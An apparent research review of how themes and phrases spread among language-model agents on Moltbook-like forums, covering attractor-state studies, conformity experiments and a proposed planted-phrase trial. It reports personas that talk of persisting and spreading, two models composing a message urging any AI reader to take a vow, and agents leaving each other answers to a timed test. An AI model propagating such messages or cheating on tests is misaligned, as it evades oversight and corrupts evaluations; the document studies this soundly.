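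Several models reached calmer and more mystical endings in a larger test. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had paired copies of seven models exchange 60 messages per conversation, all with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss state within the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. A Claude model judged which conversations had reached it, but a separate measure based on embeddings also distinguished the two groups.

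Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue and not from a particular model or prompt. But their results indicate that the model matters, since three of the seven had the same kind of dialogue and mostly did not enter the state, and the two Claude models behaved differently from each other. The prompt may matter too. Every model received the same text, which described it as an AI talking to another AI and invited it to explore whatever "calls to you", so the prompt could be a common cause of the four similar endings.

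Agents on small private forums take up the same subjects. Papadopoulos and colleagues let six agents, running on Claude and Gemini models, post freely on a local copy of Moltbook, and the agents wrote about consciousness, digital souls and continuity. They could read each other's posts but not the real site. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes another Moltbook-like setting, where Claude turned to consciousness after about 20 turns. That result is harder to use because the setting included Moltbook's own prompts and some of its data.

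### Personas that users passed on

In 2025, people began to describe chatbot personas that seemed to spread from one user's chatbot to another's. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the "parasitic" personas Adele Lopez documented that September had themes similar to those in their own experiments, and that the personas also talked about persisting and spreading. Astral Codex Ten describes one strand, known as Spiralism, as a strange religion that copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o converged on because their users talked to each other.

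These copies of GPT-4o had no forum, so the theme could pass between them only through a person. As on Moltbook, this is contagion only if the second chatbot read the first one's text, for example because the user pasted it in. The accounts of Spiralism could include both such cases and cases where users only described the idea.

One small comparison suggests that a model can pick up this kind of talk just by reading it. In a comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader reported that GPT-4o, when talking to itself, produced page after page of advice on consulting stakeholders in education. The reader also showed an exchange between GPT-4o and "Fi", a persona that also ran on GPT-4o. There, GPT-4o wrote about stillness, breath and recursion, although it had no persona description of its own and could not see Fi's. The model was the same in both conversations, so the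 difference most likely came from what it read. But the reader gave only one example of each, and the conversations may have differed in other ways.

Models can also produce a request to pass something on without a person planting it. When the experimenter paired a Claude model with Grok, the two invented a color called "synchroil", wrote vows in its honor and composed a message asking any AI that read it to take the vow. The two models had never shared a forum. Claude later remarked that they seemed stuck in a loop.

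### New texts and texts selected for spreading

Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly revise messages meant to spread between agents, and kept the versions that spread best. Whatever idea they carried, the resulting messages tended to mention resonance, formal "protocols", memories that must survive and a coming great unity. This shared style might have survived because it helps messages spread, or Kimi might write that way whenever someone asks it for an idea that spreads.

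To find out, they had Kimi write ten new texts for each idea from the original instructions, without selecting among the results. They repeated this with reworded instructions that left out some hints, such as mentions of agents losing their context between sessions. Claude judged which themes each text contained. The table gives the share of texts with each theme.

| Theme | New texts, reworded instructions | New texts, original instructions | Texts selected for spreading |
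|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes, frequencies | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Convergence or great unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Mock-technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |

Talk of consciousness was already in 96% of the new texts, so selection can't have done much to make it common, though the last column alone might suggest that it spreads very well. Resonance was slightly rarer after selection, but the seven-point gap could be chance even with 100 texts in each group. Convergence became much rarer, which suggests that selection favored other things.

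The reworded instructions help separate the prompt's influence from the model's. With the hints removed, the theme of consciousness and persistence fell from 96% to 53%, so the prompt accounted for much of it. The remaining 53% may come from the model or from the task, since a text about an idea that must survive has good reason to mention persistence. The rewording did more than remove hints, though, because mock-technical language roughly doubled, from 36% to 75%.

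The themes still seem to have some effect on spread. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model rewrite messages without them, messages with harmful ideas generally spread less well, while several others spread about as well as before. They also found messages that spread well with few of these themes. The themes can therefore have a high base rate and still have a modest effect on contagion.

They then gave the reworded instructions to five other models:

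| Model | Resonance | Consciousness and persistence | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 32B | 18% | 27% | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 24% | 36% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 18% | 44% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 1% | 12% |

Kimi's figures differ by a point or two from those in the first table. None of the models had read the others' texts for this task, yet five of the six often used the same themes. Meta's Llama 3.3 is the exception, especially on consciousness, and Papadopoulos and colleagues can't explain why. Meta released it in December 2024, about a year or more before most of the others, so the later models may have learned the themes from what people and chatbots had since written online. But Llama also comes from a different company with its own training methods, and one exception isn't enough to tell these explanations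 apart.

### How alike models are

Models resemble each other in more than their use of mystical language. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models from six companies 42 questions about reality, knowledge and human nature, with 119 possible answers. For 53 of those answers, either all eight models chose the answer every time or none ever did. Two runs of the same model gave different answers to a question 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. One shared answer, that the highest state of consciousness goes beyond the ego, resembles what models say in bliss conversations, but the models gave it without any prior conversation.

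Some of this likeness may come from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. On another questionnaire, about whether the world is good, safe and alive, the raw version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range. The post-trained version scored lower on all three, close to the eight assistants. With only one pair, we can't tell whether post-training has the same effect on other models.

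A questionnaire makes agreement easy because it limits the possible answers. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked at free writing instead. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and used embeddings to compare the final messages. Different models' conversations started close together in the embedding space and ended in different regions.

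To measure this, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own messages. All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 as a sign that the models are separate. But the score is always above 1, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers. Two models that wrote in exactly the same way would score 2. The better evidence for separation is that repeated runs of a model ended in similar places, and that models still separated when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones.

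Ko and Geiping also paired different models, which makes influence visible. Each model tended to move from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Because the baseline is a model reading a copy of itself, the test shows the effect of reading one partner instead of another, not the effect of reading a partner compared with reading none.

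### Comparing model families with and without exposure

The cross-model design supplies that missing baseline for each family of models separately. Every agent has the same persona and instructions. The researcher randomly gives half the agents in each family a feed that contains the motif, and the other half a feed that is the same in every other respect. Here is an invented result, with the share of agents that use the motif:

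| Family | Without exposure | With exposure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| B | 2% | 11% | 9 points |

In family A, about 40 of every 42 exposed agents that use the motif would have used it without reading it. In family B, nine of every 11 exposed agents that use it do so because they read it. Spread by reading is therefore easier to see in family B, although the motif would be far more common among A's agents on a forum and an observer might well study them to see how it spreads.

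The difference in family B also takes far fewer agents to detect. An 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 115 independent agents in each of B's two groups, compared with about 9,500 in each of A's. Failing to find contagion in a small trial on family A would therefore be very weak evidence that there was none.

Combining the families gives a figure that describes neither and is sometimes badly wrong. The next table uses the same rates but changes the number of agents from each family in each group.

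| Agents in each group | Without exposure | With exposure | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B in both | 21% | 26.5% | +5.5 points |
| Exposed 90% A, unexposed 90% B | 5.8% | 38.9% | +33.1 points |
| Exposed 90% B, unexposed 90% A | 36.2% | 14.1% | −22.1 points |

In the last row, reading the motif seems to make agents avoid it, although it made both families use it more. Random assignment within each family prevents the two extreme cases. On a live forum, nobody assigns the feeds, and agents on one model may gather in the submolts where the motif is common. Pooling can hide an effect even when both groups have the same mix of families. If family A made up 89% of each group, matching Claude's share of the Moltbook agents that name a model, the pooled difference would be 2.8 points, and B's strong response would barely show.

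If only one model family has a high base rate among unexposed agents, the cause is probably that model's training. If every family does, the cause could be the instructions they all received. Rewording the instructions would be a useful check, as it was for Kimi. The design's main weakness is that overlapping training data could also produce the same high rate in every family.

### Motifs that arrive through training

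An agent that has never seen a motif in its feed may still run on a model whose training data contained it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that their eight models are not independent, because they share training text, broadly similar methods and "distillation ancestry", meaning that some models were trained on the output of others. If family A writes about resonance 40% of the time without exposure, earlier chatbots may have been the source. The training data of later models could also have included descriptions of the bliss state itself, since Anthropic published excerpts from the conversations and many people wrote about them.

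Training is therefore a slow way for such talk to spread. An agent's post stays on a public website, a developer collects the page, and a later model learns from it. Every agent running on the new model is then more likely to talk this way from the start. What began as contagion has become a common cause, and deleting the original post no longer helps. A phrase can pass between agents on a forum within half an hour. Spread through training may take months or more, but it reaches agents that have never visited the forum.

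Training on forum posts can also make a trial misleading. Suppose the next version of family B learns from the forum, and its rate without exposure rises from 2% to 9% while its rate with exposure stays at 11%. The trial would then show a difference of only two points, which would suggest that the motif is mostly the model's own habit. That would be true of the new version, but the habit would have come from other agents' posts.

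Brach and colleagues tested what such text does to a model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct further on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7% at the strongest of three levels of training, but the same amount of text from Reddit brought the score down to 21.4%. Without the Reddit comparison, they might have blamed the agents for a loss that mostly came from training on forum posts of any kind. The test can't show whether the model also picked up Moltbook's phrases. Brach and colleagues see a risk that Moltbook text will reach future models, partly because the posts they collected contained 13,352 links to the site, which could lead the programs that gather training text back to it.

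The best remedy is to include models whose training ended before the motif existed. No model that finished training in 2025 can have learned about Crustafarianism's 64 Prophets during training, because the church appeared in early 2026. If agents on such a model mention the Prophets only after reading about them, training can't be the explanation. The researcher has to turn off web search and check that the developer hasn't updated the model since. A developer's published cutoff date may cover only the main training text, not material added later.

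Older models differ from newer ones in many ways besides their training text, so it helps to compare two versions from the same family. If the newer version uses the motif more often without exposure, it may have learned the motif in training. To check whether the newer version just uses more unusual language, the researcher can count similar motifs that never appeared on the forum. When a developer publishes its training text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo, the researcher can also search it for the phrase.

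This remedy does little for resonance and consciousness, because the language is centuries older than any model. At best, a researcher could use models that predate the 2025 reports of bliss states and spiral personas, and so were not trained on examples of how other AIs talk in such conversations. Such models are also becoming harder to find. Lopez-Sola and colleagues couldn't run one of their tests on Qwen3 235B because the model went out of service on 9 October 2026. Downloading an unexposed model with open weights now would keep it available for later tests.

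## Simulated forums: switching the feed on and off

Researchers who build a small forum can run it with and without a feed. This is similar to Facebook's random withholding of links, except that a simulation can withhold everything the other agents wrote. Usman and Williamson (2026) ran this comparison in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning they fixed the design and analysis before seeing the results.

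Each simulated forum had 12 agents and ran for six rounds. The agents had assigned personas and views on a question of platform policy, such as whether sites should label AI-generated content. Half began in favor and half against. In every round, each agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters, updated its position and voted on up to five posts by others.

In the control arm, agents saw only the topic and their own persona. In the feed arm, each agent also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. Two further arms added hostile accounts to the feed. Usman and Williamson ran the four arms with seven open models, four topics and four random seeds (numbers that fix a run's chance events), for a total of 448 trials. They compared arms only within blocks of four trials that shared a model, topic and seed. They counted each of the 112 blocks as one observation,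 because 12 agents that read each other's posts aren't 12 independent observations.

The feed made the agents' final posts more alike:

| Models | Blocks | Rise in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 64 | +0.0082 | 0.0043 to 0.0121 |
| Three larger models | 48 | +0.0109 | 0.0069 to 0.0151 |

On average, posts became more alike for all four topics in both groups, and for six of the seven models. Posts from the seventh, a small model called Gemma 4 E4B, became slightly less alike. The two Qwen 3.5 models had the largest increases in similarity. Usman and Williamson treated the feed's effects as secondary outcomes and did not correct for testing several of them, but a correction would hardly matter because chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 10,000 attempts for the small models and once in a million for the larger ones.

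### What the similarity score measures

Usman and Williamson turned each final post into a list of TF-IDF weights, one for each word. A word's weight is high if the post uses it often and few other posts use it. They scored each pair of posts by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 if the posts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. A trial's score is the average over all 66 pairs of its 12 final posts.

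A rise of 0.0082 in the average is small, and it adds up to 0.54 over 66 pairs. One pair could produce it by going from 0.10 to 0.64 while the other 65 stayed the same, which would be one agent copying another. A slight rise in all 66 pairs, which would be a general shift in vocabulary, could produce the same average, so the average alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

The score can also miss a phrase that every agent has adopted, because Usman and Williamson calculated the word weights separately for each trial. In the textbook formula, a word that appears in n of the 12 posts has a weight of ln(12/n). That is 1.79 for two posts, 0.69 for six and zero for all 12, so a phrase used in every post would add nothing to the similarity. Many programs use a variant that gives such words a small weight, but the weight still falls as the phrase spreads.

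Similar wording also doesn't show that agents agree. "Labels protect readers from AI content" and "Labels never protect readers from AI content" contradict each other but share nearly all their words, while "I welcome mandatory disclosure" agrees with the first and shares no words with it. Agents that rebut a post usually repeat its terms, so disagreement can raise the score as much as consensus can.

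The agents' stated positions suggest that the feed changed their wording more reliably than their opinions. Among agents that began on one side of the question, Usman and Williamson measured the share still on that side at the end. With the feed, that share fell by 3.9 percentage points in the small models (interval 1.6 to 6.8) and by 1.0 point in the larger models, where the interval included zero. The share for Qwen 3.5 4B fell by 12.5 points, which accounts for about four fifths of the small models' average drop.

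### One hostile account against four

Four accounts that push the same message might be more persuasive than one. On a live forum they usually also post more and reach more readers, so any extra influence could come from the extra exposure. Usman and Williamson matched exposure, so agents in both arms read the same amount of hostile material. In every round after the first, each agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones. With 12 agents and five such rounds, each trial had 60 hostile impressions. In one arm, a single account wrote all the hostile posts. In the other, four accounts each wrote their own version of the same argument, and the program rotated the versions among the readers.

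The main outcome was how far the agents moved towards the hostile side on a scale from −3 to +3. In the small models, four accounts moved them 0.057 further than one account did, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.125. In the larger models, four accounts moved them 0.040 less, with an interval from −0.113 to 0.035. Usman and Williamson had required in advance that any advantage for four accounts appear in at least three of the four small models and two thirds of the topics. It appeared in three of the models but only two of the four topics.

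The result makes a large effect unlikely but is inconclusive about small ones. For the small models, the interval rules out an advantage of much more than an eighth of a step on the scale. The result doesn't show that coordinated campaigns are harmless, since four accounts on a real forum would probably get more than 60 impressions. Several accounts may also persuade by being seen to agree, and no agent saw two hostile accounts agree in the same feed. The four accounts also used more varied wording than the single account, so the comparison changed both the number of accounts and the variety of wording.

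### The feed as a shared input

The comparison between the feed and the topic-only control has a similar problem. Agents in the feed arm read other agents' posts, ranked by likes. Usman and Williamson acknowledge that the rise in similarity could come from the reading, the ranking or both.

The ranking can also show all 12 agents nearly the same five posts. If each agent picks up a few words from them, the agents' posts will become more alike even if the agents don't respond to each other in any other way. This would still be contagion, but an operator could get the same result by sending every agent the same five posts, so the rise in similarity isn't evidence of a second hop.

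Usman and Williamson propose adding an arm with an unranked feed. It should come in two versions, one in which all agents read the same five randomly chosen posts and one in which each agent gets its own random five. A borrowed feed would be the other missing arm. Its agents would read the most-liked posts from a different run with the same model and topic, so nothing they wrote could come back to them or reach each other. Suppose the average similarity in each arm came out like this (the figures are invented):

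| What each agent reads besides the topic | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 |
| Five random posts from its own run, different for each agent | 0.102 |
| Five random posts from its own run, the same for all | 0.105 |
| The five most-liked posts from its own run | 0.108 |
| The five most-liked posts from another run | 0.107 |

Reading any posts would then add 0.002, having everyone read the same posts another 0.003, and choosing those posts by popularity a further 0.003. The borrowed feed would reproduce 0.007 of the total rise of 0.008, leaving only 0.001 for the agents' responses to each other. If the borrowed feed gave 0.101 instead, most of the convergence would depend on agents reading and answering their own group round after round.

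The borrowed feed allows a second check, in which researchers compare the readers' posts with the borrowed posts and with posts from a third run that the readers never saw. If the readers' posts are closer to the borrowed ones, the readers picked up wording particular to those posts. If they are equally close to both, reading more text on the topic has probably just brought out the model's usual vocabulary. Usman and Williamson published every post and vote, so the feeds to borrow already exist and the arm would need only 112 new trials.

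Giving each agent its own random draw takes some care. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated forum that scores posts by votes and age, in the style of Reddit, then adds a separate random number to each post's score for each agent so that they don't all crowd onto one dominant post. The random numbers are so large that votes have little effect on the ranking. A post with ten times as many net votes as another of the same age scores one point more, and by the formula it would rank above the other in only about 55% of feeds.

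The order of the posts matters too. In the control condition of *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70% of the agents' engagements went to the first three positions in the feed. The paper suggests that this comes from how language models process long inputs rather than from anything like scrolling, and notes that its design can't yet separate a post's rank from its place in the prompt. An unranked arm should therefore randomize both which posts appear and their order.

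#### Songs with and without a ranking

The closest existing experiment with an unranked arm is in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the song experiment of Salganik and colleagues with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Agents chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, one world of 1,440 agents saw nothing about other agents' choices. Eight worlds of 720 agents each saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order, and eight more saw the titles in order of popularity.

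The counts alone shifted every model's recommendations away from what independent agents chose. Ordering the titles by popularity shifted them further in 12 of the 13 models. Parallel worlds on the same model also ended up with different hits, as they had with people. So the agents responded to each other's choices even without a ranking. But these agents saw only counts, so the experiment can't show whether reading other agents' posts would spread a phrase.

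Models that scored higher on general ability followed the crowd less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between ability and divergence when the list was in order of popularity. This is a reason for caution about Usman and Williamson's results, since all seven of their models were small. But the larger of these converged slightly more than the smaller ones, so the two measures may not follow the same pattern.

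### Change that needs no partner

Agents can also change because they keep writing, whether or not anyone else is there. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested for this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using groups of eight copies of one Qwen3 model. The copies had private briefs about how to divide a budget. Each group was split into two halves of four, and the copies talked in pairs within their own half for 30 rounds. Before and after, they answered a ten-question personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget.

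Zheng and colleagues compared these copies with copies that had the same briefs and never talked, and with copies that spent 30 rounds reasoning alone, with the same number of calls to the model. The drift score adds up the changes in five personality traits:

| Condition | Community grant | Company budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and solitary reasoning | 1.45 | 1.43 |
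| Brief and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made the whole difference look like an effect of conversation. Solitary reasoning produced about three quarters of it, and the remaining quarter could be chance. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, guards against the same mistake with a control condition in which the model is asked to reconsider its estimate but sees no message from a peer.

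The agents' wording gave a different result. Zheng and colleagues measured the word overlap between agents in the same group and subtracted the overlap between agents in different groups. A habit of the shared model would raise both overlaps, so the difference isolates what each group developed on its own. In a version without briefs, the two groups differed only in whom their members talked to. The difference in overlap grew from 0.027 to 0.109 between rounds 5 and 30 in the grant scenario, and from 0.019 to 0.061 in the company scenario. It stayed flat or fell among the agents that reasoned alone. This is good evidence that the agents took words from their partners, though some of these words may stay in use in any conversation on one subject. Usman and Williamson's published posts would allow a similar comparison between agents in the same run and agents in different runs.

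### How adoption rises with exposure

Turning a feed on and off gives only two levels of exposure. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested 11 levels. They gave a model a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, from zero to ten, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They read the probability of each answer from the model's internal scores instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

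The probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few peers, rising steeply and then leveling off near 100%. Banerjee and Moghaddas summarized each curve by its threshold, the number of peers at which the probability reaches 50%. The table gives thresholds for two small models and two kinds of claim.

| Claim | Mistral 7B, temperature | Qwen2.5 3B, commuting time |
|---|---|---|
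| Plausible (22°C, 35 minutes) | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Borderline (35°C, 3 hours) | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Implausible (45°C, 6 hours) | 9.9 | 7.1 |

The number of peers needed to convince the agent depended on its prior beliefs and on who the peers were. When the prompt mentioned a record heat wave, the agent needed many more peers before it accepted that tomorrow would be 22°C. To accept a plausible claim, it needed three endorsements from professional meteorologists but 9.4 from people known for spreading rumors.

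An S-shaped curve makes contagion easy to miss. If an agent is unlikely to adopt a claim until five peers have endorsed it, an experiment that shows the agent one post will detect almost no effect, yet the claim could still spread widely through a forum where each agent sees dozens of endorsements.

The agents' instructions probably explain part of the shape. The standard persona included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which nearly describes a threshold. Agents with a very skeptical persona never adopted the claim, however many peers accepted it, and credulous ones adopted it after a single endorsement. A forum's default persona file could therefore determine how contagious a claim is.

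*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on questions with known answers, showing them varying numbers of peers that gave the same wrong answer. On all three question sets, the models switched to that answer more often as more peers gave it. When models changed their answers, they mostly chose the one the peers had given. If the peers' messages had merely confused them, the new answers would have spread across the other wrong options too. Adding one peer with the correct answer reduced conformity by 7.5 percentage points on one set and 16 on another.

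Which models read a forum may matter more than which models write in it. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) paired different models and scored each one both as a reader and as a source of influence. The scores varied about twice as much between readers as between sources, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. Changing which models read a forum could therefore alter how far a motif spreads, even if the posts stayed the same.

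### Predicting a crowd from one agent

If researchers could predict a forum's behavior from tests on one agent, they could check a motif before it spread. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this kind of prediction on networks of 30 agents, where 15% started out believing a claim. Very plausible claims always took over, and very implausible ones did not spread far. For claims in between, identical starting conditions sometimes led to near-total belief and sometimes to very little. The single-agent curve helps locate this uncertain region, but it can't predict how any one run there will end.

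A belief that had taken over was also hard to remove. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that never gave up the claim, up to 40% of the network, and then removed them. The remaining agents kept believing it. But at each step the prompt included a reminder that they currently held the belief, which a Moltbook agent would get only from its notes or the feed. The result therefore doesn't show that a forum's beliefs would outlast their source in the same way.

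Baumann and Starnini predicted how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents. They found that the fraction of an agent's contacts that have shared a post is not enough to predict whether the agent will share it. An agent that saw two of its ten contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When an agent saw 20 of 100 contacts share a post, the same fraction, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

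An agent may also get several chances to share, because Baumann and Starnini asked it again whenever another contact did. If f(1), f(2) and so on are its probabilities of sharing at each count, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

With invented probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the cumulative chance after three contacts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%, although the chance at any single decision is at most 40%.

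Baumann and Starnini fed the measured probabilities into a standard theory of cascades and compared its predictions with full simulations, in which a language model made every decision. They simulated four posts on three kinds of network, usually with 100 runs at each of 12 starting sizes. The predictions were good when the theory accounted for how many contacts each agent had, but the errors were large when it averaged over the number of contacts, especially on networks where a few agents have very many. On those networks, the averaged version predicted that a post needed at most 1% of agents to share it at the start in order to take over. The full version predicted between 4% and 13%.

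So single-agent responses can predict the group, but only if the test records everything the agents respond to. This was easy here because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, which is why Baumann and Starnini expected the predictions to match the group's behavior. Even with one small model and one prompt, covering up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. Adding notes, varied personas and the text of other posts would require far more.

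Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, found that accurate predictions of individual agents don't always produce accurate forecasts of the group. He fitted simple statistical models to 9,455 published simulations of 32 agents exchanging opinions. Including the neighbors' opinions improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but its benefit for group forecasts depended on the conditions. One reason is that a group forecast uses its own earlier predictions as input, so an error in one round changes what the simulated agents react to in the next.

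### When the count of adopters is wrong

All of these designs need a reliable way to recognize adoption, which is harder to score in a post than in a one-word answer. Before their main experiment, Usman and Williamson ran 80 exploratory trials, some of which tested ways of countering misinformation, and three methods of detecting it failed.

A keyword search that required all of a claim's keywords found no matches, because the agents had closely restated the claim in other words, which Usman and Williamson call paraphrase leakage. Embedding comparison detected the restatements but counted rebuttals as endorsements, because a post that denies a claim is on the same topic as one that repeats it. Two language models then judged where each agent stood at the end and gave the same label only 43.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.258, where 0 is chance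 and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 24% agreement. The judges also disagreed about the direction of the effect, so Usman and Williamson did not rank the countermeasures.

The effect of detector errors depends on whether the error rates are the same in both arms. Suppose that in both arms the detector catches 60% of adoptions and wrongly flags 5% of the other agents. If 12% of exposed agents and 4% of unexposed agents adopt a motif, the measured rates will be 11.6% and 7.2%. The measured difference is 4.4 percentage points instead of the true eight, so the experiment needs more agents to detect it.

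Detection errors that differ between the arms can make contagion appear where there is none. If nobody adopts a claim but 10% of the agents that read it write a rebuttal, an embedding detector that counts every rebuttal as adoption will report an effect of ten percentage points. A keyword detector can mislead less obviously when exposed agents repeat the original wording and unexposed agents express the same idea in their own words. It will count only the first group, so the spread of a phrase will look like the spread of an idea.

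Usman and Williamson recommend human labeling, or an automatic measure validated for telling support from opposition. Labelers should not know which arm a post came from. Researchers should also check any automatic detector against hand-labeled posts from each arm separately, because a single accuracy figure for the whole experiment would hide the errors that matter most.

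## A planted nonsense phrase: a trial for a live forum

Small simulated forums are a poor substitute for Moltbook, where agents keep notes for months and have thousands of different operators. The seeded-phrase trial is a hypothetical design for a live forum. Researchers would plant an invented phrase in some communities, log what each agent reads, and then remove the planted posts. Nobody knows how many agents would pick up the phrase, so the adoption rates below are assumptions.

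### Choosing a phrase that no agent could guess

An invented phrase, like Crustafarianism's 64 Prophets, can have a base rate of almost zero, so an agent that uses it almost certainly got it from something it read or was told.

The researchers can put an upper limit on the chance of a coincidental match if they pick the phrase at random. Three words drawn from a list of 10,000 nouns and adjectives, such as "pewter heron gravel", give a trillion possible phrases. Moltbook gets roughly 10,000 posts a day and, by De Marzo and colleagues' count, several tens of thousands of comments. If that comes to 60,000 texts a day of 50 words each, four weeks of writing contains about 84 million runs of three words. The chance that any of them matches the phrase is at most 84 million in a trillion, or less than one in 10,000.

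This limit holds whatever the agents' habits are, because the draw doesn't depend on them. It would not hold if a language model invented the phrase, since agents on the same model might favor the same words. It also doesn't cover fragments of the phrase. There are only 100 million two-word combinations, so "pewter heron" alone could be a coincidence.

A recent case suggests how agents treat wording that their models did not supply. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how researchers reported in September 2026 that thousands of AI agents had been leaving one another answers to a timed test on a disused German wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used the wiki's records to study 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. The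 more common a form was on the page, the more often the next agent used it. But some choices did not depend on the page: about 9% for names coined on the wiki, 23% for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon", and 28% for habits such as capital letters and number formats.

The 9% probably still overstates the true base rate. "R4" is an easy abbreviation to guess, and because nobody logged what the agents read, we can't rule out that they saw it on another page. A random phrase and a reading log would deal with both problems. The wiki agents also had a reason to copy, because a note was useful only if the next agent understood it. Moltbook's agents have no such reason, so copying should be much less common in the trial.

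The location of the planted posts will matter. Agents followed the wiki page 72% of the time when its majority form differed from the majority form in recent edits elsewhere. The researchers should therefore plant the phrase in comment threads as well as in posts.

### Two phrases, one log and a withdrawal

The trial uses two phrases with the same meaning. For example, "pewter heron gravel" and "velvet lantern turnip" could both mean notes that have gone out of date. Half the communities, chosen at random, get the heron phrase, and the other half get the lantern phrase. The same seed accounts post on the same schedule in both halves.

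Each half is then the other's comparison group. If agents in the heron communities use the heron phrase and agents in the lantern communities don't, a sitewide change can't be the reason, because it would have reached both. Agents might also post more, or more strangely, when unfamiliar accounts start talking nonsense. Matching the seed posts controls for this, because both halves get such posts.

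Researchers have to log what agents read, either on the operators' machines or on the site's server. A server log records which posts the site sent to an agent. A log on the operator's machine is better because it records everything that entered the model's context, including search results and messages from the operator. Either way, the researchers need the text and time of each reading and whatever the agent saved in its notes.

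After two weeks, the researchers delete the planted posts and keep logging for another two. They then sort the users of the heron phrase by what their logs contained before they first wrote it:

| Where the agent had read the phrase | What its use of the phrase indicates |
|---|---|
| A planted post | A first hop |
| Only posts by agents that had picked it up | A second hop or later |
| Both | At least a first hop |
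| Nowhere in the log | A route the log missed, such as an operator or a screenshot |

The second row is the hardest test of spread, as the m/askmoltys case showed. Waiting for new agents to join after the deletion would be slow, since by October only a few tens of new agents a day became active on all of Moltbook. If the site cooperates, it can instead withhold the planted posts from randomly chosen members of each community from the start, as Facebook did with links. These agents can read the phrase only in posts by agents that adopted it.

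The researchers should count only an agent's own use of the phrase and record quotations and questions such as "what is pewter heron gravel?" separately. Exact matching makes the phrase far easier to detect than a paraphrased opinion.

### How many agents the trial needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offers a rule for estimating sample sizes that is short enough to memorize. For two proportions, the number of agents in each group is

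n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With that many agents, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is a rounded 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a result must reach to be significant and 0.84 is the extra margin that makes it do so 80% of the time.

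Suppose reading raises the share of agents using a familiar motif from 20% to 25%. Then p is 0.225, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,116. Using 20% for p gives 1,024, which is slightly too few. For an invented phrase that rises from 0 to 3%, p is 0.015 and d is 0.03, so n is about 263. The trial needs less than a quarter as many agents with the invented phrase, although the effect is smaller.

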